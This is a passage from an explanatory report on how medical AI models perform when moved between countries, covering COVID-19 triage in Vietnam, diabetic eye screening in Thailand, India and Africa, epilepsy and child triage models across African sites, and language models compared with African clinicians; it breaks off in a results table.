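| Patients | Emergency patients of all kinds | Emergency patients of all kinds | Intensive care patients in infectious-disease hospitals |
| People without COVID-19 | Patients from before the pandemic | Pandemic patients who tested negative | Mostly patients with other infections |
| Share with COVID-19 | About 5%, set by matching | 4% to 12% | 65% to 75% |
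| Period | December 2017 to June 2020 | December 2019 to March 2021 | November 2020 to December 2022 |

The base rate is the most striking difference. It explains why so few of the cleared patients were free of COVID-19, but a change in the base rate alone does not lower the AUC.

Differences among the patients without COVID-19 are a more likely cause. Yang and colleagues point out that COVID-19 is harder to tell from bacterial pneumonia, which the Vietnamese hospitals often treat, than from a broken leg. Fever, fast breathing and an abnormal white-cell count distinguish a COVID-19 patient from most people in an English emergency department, but not from someone with another severe infection.

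In Oxford's own data, changing the comparison group raised the AUC by 0.08. In a test in spring 2020, the original emergency model had an AUC of 0.881 when Soltan and colleagues compared its predictions with PCR results. They then kept the same hospitals and COVID-19 patients, but replaced the patients who had tested negative or had not been tested with similar patients from before the pandemic, and the AUC rose to 0.960. They made the change because PCR misses some infections, which may explain part of the increase.

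Severity alone seems a weaker explanation. In the same period, the Oxford model for admitted patients had an AUC of 0.930 among those who later needed intensive care and 0.895 among those with respiratory symptoms. Only 91 of the admitted patients had COVID-19, so these figures are rough. An ordinary English intensive care unit also treats people after strokes, accidents and operations, which makes its COVID-19 patients easier to pick out than those in an infectious disease hospital.

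The effect of the difference in dates is hard to assess. By the end of 2022, vaccines and new variants had changed who became seriously ill. But the unchanged UK model did about as badly on the later Vietnamese patients (0.562 and 0.489) as on all of them, so there is no sign that its performance fell steeply during those two years.

Some of the differences are related to resources. In the joint-training study, respiratory rate and temperature were the predictors that differed most between the UK and Ho Chi Minh City. Yang and colleagues suggest that staff on busy wards may not have counted breaths carefully unless a patient looked unwell, and that the hospital's non-digital thermometers gave less detailed readings. Respiratory rate was also the most important predictor in their XGBoost model. The Vietnamese records also contain some values that look impossible, such as a haemoglobin of 11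 grams per litre. This is probably a unit error, since 11 grams per decilitre, ten times as much, would be unremarkable in a sick patient. The team kept such values to see how well the model performed on real data. Careless measurement and bad records can also occur in rich countries, but short staffing makes them more likely.

Uncertain diagnoses do not seem to explain the model's poor performance. The Hanoi records often did not show which test a patient had received, so the researchers also accepted written diagnoses of COVID-19. When they kept only the patients with a PCR result, the AUC was 0.492, no better than before. Ethnicity could be a factor, since most of the UK patients were white and most of the Vietnamese patients were Southeast Asian, but the researchers did not have the data to examine errors by demographic group.

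Two other studies of COVID-19 models are also evidence against a simple rule that models fail when moved from rich countries to poorer ones. In *COVID-19 machine learning model predicts outcomes in older patients*, Mamandipoor, Bruno and colleagues (2022) built a model on 2,858 patients aged 70 or over in European intensive care units and tested it on 616 in Asia, Africa and the Americas. It predicted death in intensive care with an AUC of 0.89, so it still ranked patients well by risk on other continents, though in the same type of ward. However, predicting death among people known to have COVID-19 is a different task from diagnosing it. The model could also use information such as whether a patient had needed a ventilator, which indicates high risk in any country.

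Safdari, Keshav and colleagues (2025), in *The external validity of machine learning-based prediction scores from hematological parameters*, did study diagnosis. Their models, trained on blood counts from an Italian hospital, had an AUC of 0.69 on patients in Brazil, a middle-income country, and 0.65 on patients from other Western European hospitals. Performance therefore fell at least as much between rich countries as it did in Brazil. However, the Western European test used only four blood values and included patients up to five weeks into their stay, so these two figures are not strictly comparable either.

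To separate the effect of country from that of hospital type, researchers would need emergency patients from ordinary hospitals and intensive care patients with serious infections, in both England and Vietnam. All four groups would have to come from the same months, with the same predictors measured in the same way and COVID-19 defined by the same PCR test. By the usual rule of thumb, each group would need at least 100 people with COVID-19 and 100 without. If the Oxford model failed on English patients with serious infections and worked in an ordinary Vietnamese emergency department, the type of hospital would be the cause. If it worked in both English groups and failed in both Vietnamese ones, the cause would be something that differs between the countries, such as measurement, treatment or the patients themselves. Each group would also need more than one hospital, because practices differ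 between hospitals. Even then, two countries could not represent all rich and poor ones.

Part of this test would require no new data from Vietnam. The English records already include patients who went on to intensive care, so researchers could pick out those with serious infections and run the 14-predictor model on them.

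## Google's diabetic eye screening in Thailand and India

Google's model for diabetic eye disease has performed much better abroad than the Oxford COVID-19 model. It was more sensitive than local graders in Thailand, which supplied none of its training images. But in Thai clinics it couldn't read many of the photographs nurses took, so those patients didn't get the immediate result it was meant to give.

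### The task and the training images

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, so health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. A grader looks for signs such as bleeding and tiny bulges in the vessels, and rates the retinopathy on an international scale as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (when fragile new vessels grow). The grader also checks for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Patients with macular oedema, or with moderate or worse retinopathy, have "referable" disease, meaning they should see an eye doctor.

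In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues used 128,175 photographs to train a neural network to do this grading. The images came from EyePACS, which runs screening through clinics in the United States, and from three eye hospitals in India, so the training data included people from a lower-middle-income country from the start. But 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees in the United States did the labelling.

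The version researchers later tested in Thailand probably relied more on American patients. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, added many more EyePACS images, bringing the training set to more than 1.6 million photographs of 238,610 people. They also raised the resolution, so a lesion that had filled one pixel or less now filled about seven.

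Gulshan's team tested the original model on new images from EyePACS and from three French hospitals, and the AUC was 0.99 on both. At the threshold meant for screening, sensitivity on the American images was 97.5% and specificity was 93.4%. These figures exclude 1,158 of the 9,946 American images, which ophthalmologists did not judge fully readable. Unreadable images later caused trouble in Thailand, but they were already a problem in the American data. When the team counted them as referable, as a cautious clinic would, specificity fell to 84.0%, so the model would have referred 16% of the images that were readable and showed no referable disease.

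### Stored photographs from the Thai national programme

Thailand, an upper-middle-income country, has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Its national screening programme began in 2013 with a target of screening at least 60% of diabetic patients in each region. It has reached fewer than half, partly because it lacks trained graders.

Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues ran the model on stored photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 health regions, which clinics had taken with cameras from several manufacturers (*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, 2019). They compared the model with the nurses, technicians and general ophthalmologists who grade images for the programme. They left out 4,595 of the 29,943 images (15.3%) that the grader, the model or both had marked unreadable.

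On the remaining images, the model detected moderate or worse retinopathy with a sensitivity of 96.8%, compared with 73.4% for the graders. Its specificity was 95.6%, compared with 98.0% for the graders. Individual graders' sensitivity ranged from 41% to 91%.

Both sensitivities are probably too high. Retina specialists mainly re-examined images on which the model and the grader disagreed, plus a small sample of the rest. The researchers otherwise took a grade shared by both as correct, so a case that both had missed did not count as a miss. When Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used the sample to correct for this, the model's sensitivity fell to 86.2% and the graders' to 61.1%. The model's lead remained about 25 points. The study also excluded patients with certain other retinal diseases, whom a screening clinic cannot exclude in advance.

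### Rejected photographs in eleven clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses used the model with patients, which tests on stored images cannot show. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, they regularly visited 11 Thai clinics over eight months to observe and interview nurses. The clinics were trying out the model on the basis of its European clearance. Before the trial, nurses had sent their photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to ten weeks for an answer, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. The model was supposed to give an answer in less than ten minutes.

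Google's system often gave no result. It was designed to refuse images below a certain quality, because a blur or a dark area can hide signs of disease. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some lost time retaking or editing pictures. The system also had to upload every image to a remote server, and one nurse said the slow connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in the first two hours of the day.

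During the study, the team changed how it handled rejected images. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began to review these images alongside the patients' medical records, so the clinic no longer referred all these patients automatically. This saved some patients a needless trip, but it gave work back to specialists, whose scarcity was a main reason for using the model.

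The nurses may have been wrong about some of the rejected images. In the earlier study of stored photographs, specialists reviewed about 1,000 images on which the model and the regional grader disagreed about readability, and they sided with the model 71% of the time. A more lenient quality threshold would have rejected fewer photographs, but the model would then have graded some that specialists consider unreadable.

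### The study of 7,651 patients

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study that ran alongside the fieldwork, at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. It included 7,651 patients, and the model gave its readings during the visit. Regional retina specialists read every image as a safety check, and a separate panel of retina specialists set the reference grades.

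| Vision-threatening disease | Model | Regional retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

Only the difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Vision-threatening disease here means severe retinopathy, proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for moderate or worse retinopathy.

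The model did at least as well as retina specialists, a harder test than it would face in practice, since the programme's usual graders are not retina specialists. Yuan and Lee (2022) make this point in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, but they see it as a gap in the evidence, because specificity might be worse than in the study if a health service combined the model with its ordinary graders. They add that the study did not prove the main hoped-for benefits, including better attendance at follow-up, and that a poorer country may lack the specialists to treat the extra patients screening finds.

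The clinics referred 2,412 of the patients (31.5%) for suspected disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician, a trade journal, reports that 8% to 39% of the images in this study failed the quality threshold. The range presumably reflects differences between clinics.

Those two percentages show how the same model can help one clinic and burden another. Suppose two clinics each screen 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have vision-threatening disease. Each patient has one photograph, which is equally likely to be unreadable whether or not the patient has the disease. On readable photographs, the model has the sensitivity and specificity in the table. Both clinics refer everyone whose photograph the model flags or rejects.

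| | Clinic rejecting 8% | Clinic rejecting 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a readable image | 920 | 610 |
| Flagged by the model | 122 | 81 |
| Referred in total | 202 | 471 |
| Healthy patients referred | 110 | 376 |
| Share of healthy patients cleared | 88% | 58% |

A published specificity of 95.4% would be accurate at both clinics, but the clinic with poor photographs would send more than three times as many healthy people to a specialist. Thailand has one retina specialist for every 22,500 people with diabetes, so those appointments would delay care for patients who need treatment. Changing the model's threshold for disease would do little to reduce the unnecessary referrals, because most of them come from images the model never graded.

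### Routine use in India since 2019

The best evidence on everyday use comes from the Aravind Eye Hospitals in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where the model has screened more than 600,000 patients. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew random samples about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023. American ophthalmologists graded the resulting 4,537 images, one per patient, from 45 sites including hospitals, diabetes clinics and local eye centres.

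For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the model had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% on readable images. It rated four such cases as moderate, but that rating also leads to referral, so none of these patients would have been missed. For the broader group that includes macular oedema, 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease would not have been referred. Of the eyes that the model rated severe or proliferative, 50.7% really were, which is a good result for a condition found in 3.7% of readable images.

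The model rejected 947 of the 4,537 images (20.9%) as unreadable, a share no better than in Thailand and more images than the 674 it graded as moderate or worse. The ophthalmologists considered only 596 (13.1%) unreadable, so they could read at least 351 of the images the model had rejected. Brant and colleagues explain that the quality threshold was deliberately strict, to give the disease grader better images. Part of the model's high accuracy therefore comes from excluding difficult images.

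The model rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people, probably because of cataracts and pupils that do not open fully. The share of patients who left without a result may have been lower, since staff could take up to three pictures of each eye and use drops to widen the pupils if all of them were rejected.

The study also kept only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, which may have removed some of the hardest. Most of its authors worked for Google or Aravind, and Aravind had supplied some of the original training images. The Indian results are therefore closer to a check on the model in a familiar setting than to a test of transfer. *Performance of a Deep-Learning Algorithm vs Manual Grading for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Rajan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) has the same limitation. It tested the model on 3,049 patients at Aravind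 and Sankara Nethralaya, two of the three Indian hospitals that had provided training data.

In October 2024, Google announced that it had licensed the model to Forus Health and AuroLab in India and Perceptra in Thailand, with a joint goal of 6 million free screenings over ten years. Google (2025) put Perceptra's share at about 1 million. The partners still needed local approvals at the time of the announcement. Hagen, in *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*, reports a plan to bring the model into Thai public hospitals. However, the Thai accuracy figures come from a supervised study that ended in March 2020. Regular random samples like Aravind's would show whether those figures hold in ordinary Thai clinics, if the partners also publish how many images the model rejects.

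### A Singapore model in Zambia

A separate group, Bellemo, Lim and colleagues (2019), tested transfer between two countries that differ far more in income. In *Artificial intelligence using deep learning*, they trained a model on 76,370 retinal images from 13,099 patients in Singapore's national screening programme and tested it on 4,504 images of 1,574 people with diabetes in Zambia, a lower-middle-income country. A mobile unit had taken the Zambian images in five towns in Copperbelt province in 2012.

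The AUC for referable disease was 0.973, with a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 89.0%. The model found 99.4% of the eyes with severe or proliferative retinopathy. These figures include unreadable images, which the researchers counted as referable. But the images were several years old when the results appeared, so the study tested grading and could not reveal the delays and extra trips that Beede's team saw in Thailand.

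Newer results from neighbouring Tanzania are less favourable. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a test of four commercial systems on 689 patients from a regional screening programme. One was SELENA+, which Singapore uses nationally. Its sensitivity was 91.8%, about the same as the Singapore model's in Zambia, but its specificity was only 72.9%. The other three had similarly low specificities, from 70% to 79%. Sensitivity rose in all four when the researchers excluded images that human graders found unreadable.

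### Ancestry, cameras and national income

In retinal grading, the outcome to be predicted is an expert's grade of the same photograph that the model analyses, and the grading scale is international. A retinal haemorrhage means much the same in Bangkok as in California. The link between predictor and outcome is therefore less likely to change between countries than when a model predicts a future event, such as a death or a new offence.

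Patients' ancestry seems to make little difference to how well these models perform. The best evidence is a study in north-east London, described in Retinal Physician, that ran eight commercial systems on 201,438 routine visits to one screening programme by people of many ethnic backgrounds. Each system's results typically varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups. The choice of system mattered much more. Among people with no retinopathy, the least accurate system wrongly flagged 61.4% and the most accurate 4.3%.

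The type of photograph strongly affects how well a model performs. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested another Singapore-developed model, built on hospital images of patients with widened pupils. In India, field workers went from house to house with a handheld camera and did not use drops to widen the pupils. On their images of 11,199 people, the model recognised only 63% of the eyes with referable disease, and only 30% of the eyes it labelled referable had such disease. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a model trained on pictures of this kind, taken by field workers at 20 Indian sites, which reached an AUC of 0.99. That figure comes from internal validation, which tends to overstate performance, but this alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Training on the right kind of image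 probably accounts for much of it.

The Google studies also show that national income is a poor guide to how many photographs will be readable.

| Photographs | Unreadable | Judged by | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French hospitals | 0.2% | Ophthalmologists | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| American clinics | 11.6% | Ophthalmologists | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Thai programme, stored images | 15.3% | Grader, model or both | 96.8% (86.2% corrected) | 95.6% (93.4% corrected) |
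| Indian sites, routine use | 20.9% | Model | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The definitions of disease and of "unreadable" vary somewhat between rows, so small differences mean little. But the gap between France and the United States, both rich countries, is larger than the gap between the United States and Thailand. The French images come from a public research collection, which may explain why almost all were clear. A hospital that judged the model by the French results alone would have had no reason to expect the later rejections.

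Income still matters indirectly, since good lighting, a fast connection and enough time for each patient all cost money. A clinic can often fix shortcomings in these without retraining the model, and the gain from a prompt result can be large. In *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, the International Centre for Eye Health reports a randomised trial of 2,378 people at 24 Tanzanian hospitals. Half had AI-supported screening with an immediate result and counselling, while the others waited for a health worker to grade their images. Among those with referable disease, 35.9% of the AI group saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the others, so most patients in both groups had still not seen one by then.

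## Epilepsy and child triage models moved between African countries

A hospital in a poorer country could also take a model from a neighbouring country, where diseases, staffing and equipment may be more like its own. Two research projects tested this in sub-Saharan Africa. An epilepsy questionnaire built at one site was usually less accurate at other sites than a version built there, and the same answer could raise the estimated chance of epilepsy in one country and lower it in another. A Ugandan model for triaging sick children ranked Kenyan children by risk fairly well, but it greatly overestimated that risk.

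### Epilepsy models from five sites

About 80% of people with epilepsy live in low- and middle-income countries, where specialists are scarce. In *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms*, Duta, Kariuki and colleagues (2025) studied models that could help non-specialist health workers recognise active convulsive epilepsy, meaning at least two unprovoked seizures, one of them in the past year. Their data came from door-to-door surveys conducted from 2007 to 2011 at five sites: Agincourt in South Africa, Ifakara in Tanzania, Iganga in Uganda, Kilifi in Kenya and Kintampo in Ghana. Of the 5,108 people included, 2,243 had the condition.

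The predictors were the answers to eight yes/no questions. Five are about whether, during an episode, the person bites their tongue, wets themselves, loses contact with their surroundings, looks dazed or stiffens. The other three are about whether the person has stomach ache beforehand, whether they see odd things beforehand, such as flashing lights, and whether anything seems to trigger the episodes.

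The team trained three simple kinds of model, including logistic regression, on each site's answers alone and tested them at the other four sites. They then added sites to the training data one at a time. Finally, they trained on four sites and tested on the fifth, leaving out each site in turn (leave-one-site-out).

The table gives median AUCs. The fourth column is a simple average of the home results at the four sites each model was moved to.

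| Site | Its own model, at home | Its own model, at the other four sites | Those four sites' own models, at home | Model trained on the other four sites, tested here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agincourt | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Ifakara | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Iganga | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Kilifi | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Kintampo | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Across all sites, the median AUC fell from 0.94 at a model's home site to 0.91 elsewhere. The Kilifi model lost the most, while the Ifakara and Kintampo models did slightly better away from home. This is probably because some populations are harder to classify than others. Even a locally trained model reached only 0.89 in Ifakara, so a model from there usually has an easier task elsewhere. A fairer test is to compare each imported model with the local models at its destinations, and all five imported models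 did worse, by roughly 0.02 to 0.08. The evidence is strongest for the Agincourt and Kilifi models. Of the 11 significant differences found in 30 tests of home against away results, ten involved one of these two sites.

Models trained on four sites did about as well at the fifth as that site's own model. In Kilifi, the model trained on data from the other four countries had the same AUC as the one trained on Kilifi's own data, 0.97. This may be partly because four sites supply more records than one. But Kilifi had the most people of any site (1,584) and its model performed worst at other sites, so the variety of the training data probably matters more than the amount.

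An earlier study of the same surveys also found that pooled data worked well. In *Development and validation of a diagnostic aid for convulsive epilepsy*, Jones, Kariuki and colleagues (2023) reported a leave-one-site-out AUC of 0.94 and turned their pooled model into a free phone app. The model had an AUC of 0.95 on 246 new patients in Kilifi in 2021 and 2022. Kilifi had supplied some of the training data, so this tested the model in a later period but not in a new place.

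All these AUCs are probably too high. Jones and colleagues had chosen the eight questions using data from all five sites, so no site was completely new to the models. The people without epilepsy may also have been too easy to recognise. Although Duta and colleagues describe everyone in their data as having suspected epilepsy, the original survey included 2,032 comparison people picked at random from local censuses (Ngugi, Bottomley and colleagues, 2013, *Prevalence of active convulsive epilepsy in sub-Saharan Africa and associated risk factors*). Most people picked that way have never had an episode to describe, whereas a clinic has to distinguish epilepsy from fainting and other causes of collapse, which is harder.

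### Why the best settings differed between sites

In the logistic regressions, a "yes" to six of the eight questions raised the estimated chance of epilepsy at some sites (a positive weight) and lowered it at others (a negative weight). The other two were consistent across sites: wetting oneself raised the estimate, and saying that something brings on the episodes lowered it. Some of the reversals may be due to chance. Each model was trained on only about 500 to 1,100 people, and some questions overlap, such as those about losing contact and looking dazed, so the fitting can shift weight between them with little effect on the score.

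The best threshold also varied. With a threshold of 20%, the Kilifi model's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.38 lower at other sites than in Kilifi, but with a threshold of 80% it was only 0.05 lower. For the Agincourt model, raising the threshold from 20% to 80% widened the gap from 0.10 to 0.17. Duta and colleagues suggest that adjusting only the intercept or the threshold may be enough at a new site. A new threshold would have recovered much of the Kilifi model's lost accuracy. But neither change can reverse the sign of a weight, so some answers would still shift the model's prediction in the wrong direction.

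One possible cause is that people describe seizures differently. The survey teams asked their questions in four languages, and looking dazed was the most commonly reported symptom in Iganga but one of the least common in Ifakara.

Epilepsy itself also differed between the sites, even between Kilifi and Ifakara, which are in neighbouring countries that were both low-income at the time, and where the teams used Kiswahili. In *Clinical features, proximate causes, and consequences of active convulsive epilepsy in Africa*, Kariuki, Matuja and colleagues (2013) found that 64.5% of people with epilepsy in Kilifi had focal seizures, which start in one part of the brain, compared with 31.3% in Ifakara. About 35% in Kilifi had had a seizure, or a run of seizures, lasting at least half an hour, compared with 5% in Ifakara. Ngugi and colleagues estimated that parasites and severe infections accounted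 for 31% of adult cases in Kilifi, 62% in Ifakara and 9% in Agincourt.

Seizure type cannot fully explain why the weights varied. They varied just as widely when Duta and colleagues kept only the patients with generalised seizures, which involve both sides of the brain from the start.

### A Ugandan triage model in two Kenyan hospitals

Many hospitals in poorer countries see children in order of arrival, so a very sick child may wait behind healthier ones. In *Smart triage*, Mawji, Li and colleagues (2022) built a model to sort the queue, using records of 1,612 children at a hospital in Jinja, eastern Uganda. Uganda was then a low-income country, and the surveys of published models found almost no data from such countries.

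The model estimates the chance that a child will need to stay in hospital for more than a day. It uses age, temperature, heart rate, blood oxygen and upper-arm circumference, which shows how well nourished a child is. Staff also record whether the child is pale, has swelling or is struggling to breathe, and whether the parent thinks the child needs admission. Children with a risk above 40% are emergencies, those with a risk of 8% or less are non-urgent, and the rest are priority cases. The model's AUC in Jinja was 0.86.

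*External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* (Kigo, Kamau and colleagues, 2024) tested a model developed in Jinja, Uganda, on 2,539 children at Mbagathi hospital and 2,464 at Kiambu hospital, both in urban Kenya. The AUC was 0.83 at Mbagathi and 0.78 at Kiambu, although the children had different illnesses from those in Jinja. Malaria accounted for 45% of admissions in Jinja, but 3% at Mbagathi and none at Kiambu, where malaria does not spread locally. At both Kenyan hospitals, most admitted children had pneumonia.

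The model's predicted risks were far too high at the two Kenyan hospitals. In Jinja, 22.6% of the children were admitted or met the study's other criteria for serious illness, compared with 8.9% at Mbagathi and 4.5% at Kiambu. The model gave every child it rated as an emergency a risk of at least 40%. Of these children, 69% were admitted in Jinja but only about 30% at each Kenyan hospital. Kigo and colleagues attribute the error to the lower admission rates and to the rarity of pallor, a sign of the anaemia that malaria often causes.

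The researchers corrected the baseline risk by lowering the intercept from −32.888 to −34.393 at Mbagathi and −34.201 at Kiambu, which divided every child's predicted odds of admission by about 4.5 and 3.7 respectively. The corrected risks fitted the observed rates well at Kiambu but still differed significantly from them at Mbagathi. The calibration slope at Mbagathi was 0.72, where 1 is ideal and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme, so the scores there probably needed rescaling as well.

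The correction also made the old thresholds unusable. At Mbagathi, a child would have needed an original score of 75% to reach the 40% threshold for an emergency. Kigo and colleagues therefore chose new thresholds for each hospital.

| Hospital and version | Thresholds | Non-urgent | Priority | Emergency | Admitted children rated non-urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinja, original | 8% and 40% | 41% | 39% | 20% | 34 of 364 |
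| Mbagathi, original | 8% and 40% | 41% | 40% | 18% | 17 of 226 |
| Mbagathi, corrected | 2.6% and 13% | 52% | 30% | 18% | 23 of 226 |
| Kiambu, original | 8% and 40% | 54% | 40% | 5% | 21 of 112 |
| Kiambu, corrected | 2.0% and 10.8% | 47% | 44% | 9% | 18 of 112 |

Kigo and colleagues conclude that the distribution of children across triage classes did not change significantly. That fits the emergency class at Mbagathi, but 282 more children there were classed as non-urgent, and six of them were later admitted. At Kiambu the emergency class grew by more than half and included 51 of the admitted children, up from 41. These shifts all come from the team's new thresholds, since the correction did not change how the children ranked. A hospital that only wants to sort its queue could keep the Ugandan formula and move the thresholds, though the percentages it gives would stay too high.

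The test conditions were probably favourable to the model. Some of the model's developers took part, and trained study nurses measured the children with the same equipment as in Jinja. The nurses enrolled children only on weekdays between 8 am and 5 pm and left out those who needed treatment within 15 minutes of arrival, so many of the sickest are missing. Admission is also an imperfect measure of illness, because it depends on the judgement of local doctors.

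A larger test found that a child's age could affect the model's accuracy more than the country did. Zhang, Wiens and colleagues (2024), in *Geographical validation of the Smart Triage Model by age group*, ran the model on 11,595 children under five from the two Kenyan hospitals and three more in Uganda. The overall AUC was 0.81, but among newborns it was only 0.62. Correcting the baseline risk and rescaling the scores did little to improve how the model ranked newborns by risk. Re-estimating all the weights raised the AUC to 0.83 in internal validation. The original model also overestimated risk at Gulu, one of the Ugandan hospitals, so it could need correcting even when moved between hospitals within Uganda.

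Hospitals have since used the model with patients. In *Implementation of Smart Triage combined with a quality improvement program*, Ansermino, Pillay and colleagues (2025) introduced a recalibrated version at Mbagathi and Jinja, along with staff training and weekly feedback. During the programme, the typical wait for intravenous antibiotics fell from 171 to 73 minutes at Mbagathi and rose at Kiambu, which did not use the model. However, the wait at Mbagathi had jumped by 74 minutes just before the programme began, so much of the fall may only have reversed that jump. Jinja, where the model came from, saw no lasting improvement. Ranking patients better cannot fix the shortages of staff and drugs that both hospitals had.

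### National income as a guide to similarity

The triage predictors kept their meaning across countries better than the epilepsy questions did. A thermometer or an oxygen sensor works the same way in Uganda and Kenya, whereas an answer about a seizure depends on memory, language and what people consider worth reporting. Still, when Zhang and colleagues refitted the triage model to the new hospitals, heart rate and swelling were no longer significant predictors, and older age predicted a lower risk of admission instead of a higher one. Malaria may be part of the reason, since it was more common among the older children.

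People in "low- and middle-income" countries can differ as much from one another as from people in richer countries. At the time of the epilepsy surveys, South Africa was an upper-middle-income country and the other four were low-income. The Kenyan model did worst when tested in the other countries, although three of those four were also low-income. If income were a good guide to how well a model transfers, the South African model should have done worst. The study had only one site per country, so it cannot separate national differences from local ones, and its records are now more than 15 years old. Still, it clearly shows that data from one poor country do not always represent the rest.

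A large new dataset from Kilifi would raise the share of data from poorer countries, but a model built on it alone might do little for patients in Ifakara. The same number of records spread over several countries would probably help more. Neither project tested a model from a rich country on the same people, so it is unknown whether data from a neighbouring country are a better substitute for local data than European or American data.

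A hospital choosing a model would learn more by comparing its patients' ages, its admission rate and the local causes of disease with those in the training data. Kigo and colleagues plan to study whether simple facts, such as the admission rate or how common malaria is, can predict the correction the model needs at a given hospital. If so, a new hospital could adjust the Ugandan model without first collecting data on thousands of children.

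## General-purpose language models in clinics in Africa and Asia

A clinic without patient records can use a general-purpose large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, even though it cannot build its own model or correct an imported one. Such models have scored higher than local clinicians on written questions from African health workers. In a Kenyan trial of nearly 10,000 patients, however, those whose clinicians had help from a language model did not clearly fare better than the rest.

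### Text in place of patient records

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights slightly after each error. They then train it further to follow instructions. Its medical knowledge comes from textbooks, guidelines, research papers and web pages, so it has no training population, meaning a group of patients with known outcomes.

Most of the text used to train general-purpose language models is in English, and much of it describes medicine in rich countries. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) puts the share of American English at more than 90%. That figure is second-hand and hard to check, because leading developers don't publish what their training data contain.

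A general-purpose language model may understand Hausa less well than English, follow an American guideline where the national one differs, or recommend a drug that the clinic cannot get. It may also misjudge which diseases are common locally. This can vary even between neighbouring countries. In the child triage studies, for example, the prevalence of malaria differed between the Ugandan and Kenyan hospitals.

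A language model has no intercept to re-estimate, but a clinic can adapt it by describing local diseases, drugs and guidelines in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each question. This requires no patient records. In *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) consider such "out of the box" use key to reaching many countries, because frontline health workers often keep no records that could be used to train a model. However, nobody can tell in advance how much these instructions will affect the model's answers.

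### Questions from African health workers

Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024), in *AfriMed-QA*, collected 15,275 medical questions in English from 621 contributors in 16 African countries and tested 30 models. On multiple-choice questions from medical experts, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 79% right, 8.9 percentage points below its score on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The gap was 5.6 points for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.5 for Gemma-2B, the smallest model in the study. Clinics with slow connections would need a model small enough to run on their own computers, but most models with fewer than 10 billion weights scored only 40% to 60%.

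The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap. For example, African cancer patients typically seek care later than Western ones, which changes how doctors manage them at the first visit, and treatment depends on the drugs and equipment available. But the gap can't be attributed to geography alone. The African questions may have been harder, and the American ones had been public for years, so the models could have been trained on them. The models also did relatively well on questions that mentioned African places, although trainees wrote most of those and may have made them easier. General models outscored specialised medical models of similar size, which supports the case for using general ones.

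Multiple-choice exams are a poor measure of the advice a health worker would get from a model. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to describe typical cases and ask a question about each. Five models answered the questions, as did Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses. Experts rated the answers to 506 questions on 11 criteria, including understanding of the local context, using a scale of 1 to 5. In English, Google's Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. Gemini scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners on average, and all five models scored higher than the clinicians on every criterion.

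Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, found much the same in Kenya. They gave 507 cases written by nurses to 51 Kenyan doctors and to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. They prompted each model to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines where appropriate. Six experienced Kenyan family physicians rated the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

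| Criterion (5 is best) | Doctors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| No critical information left out | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Little harm possible if followed | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Attention to local culture and resources | 4.33 | up to 4.86 (o3) |
| No unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

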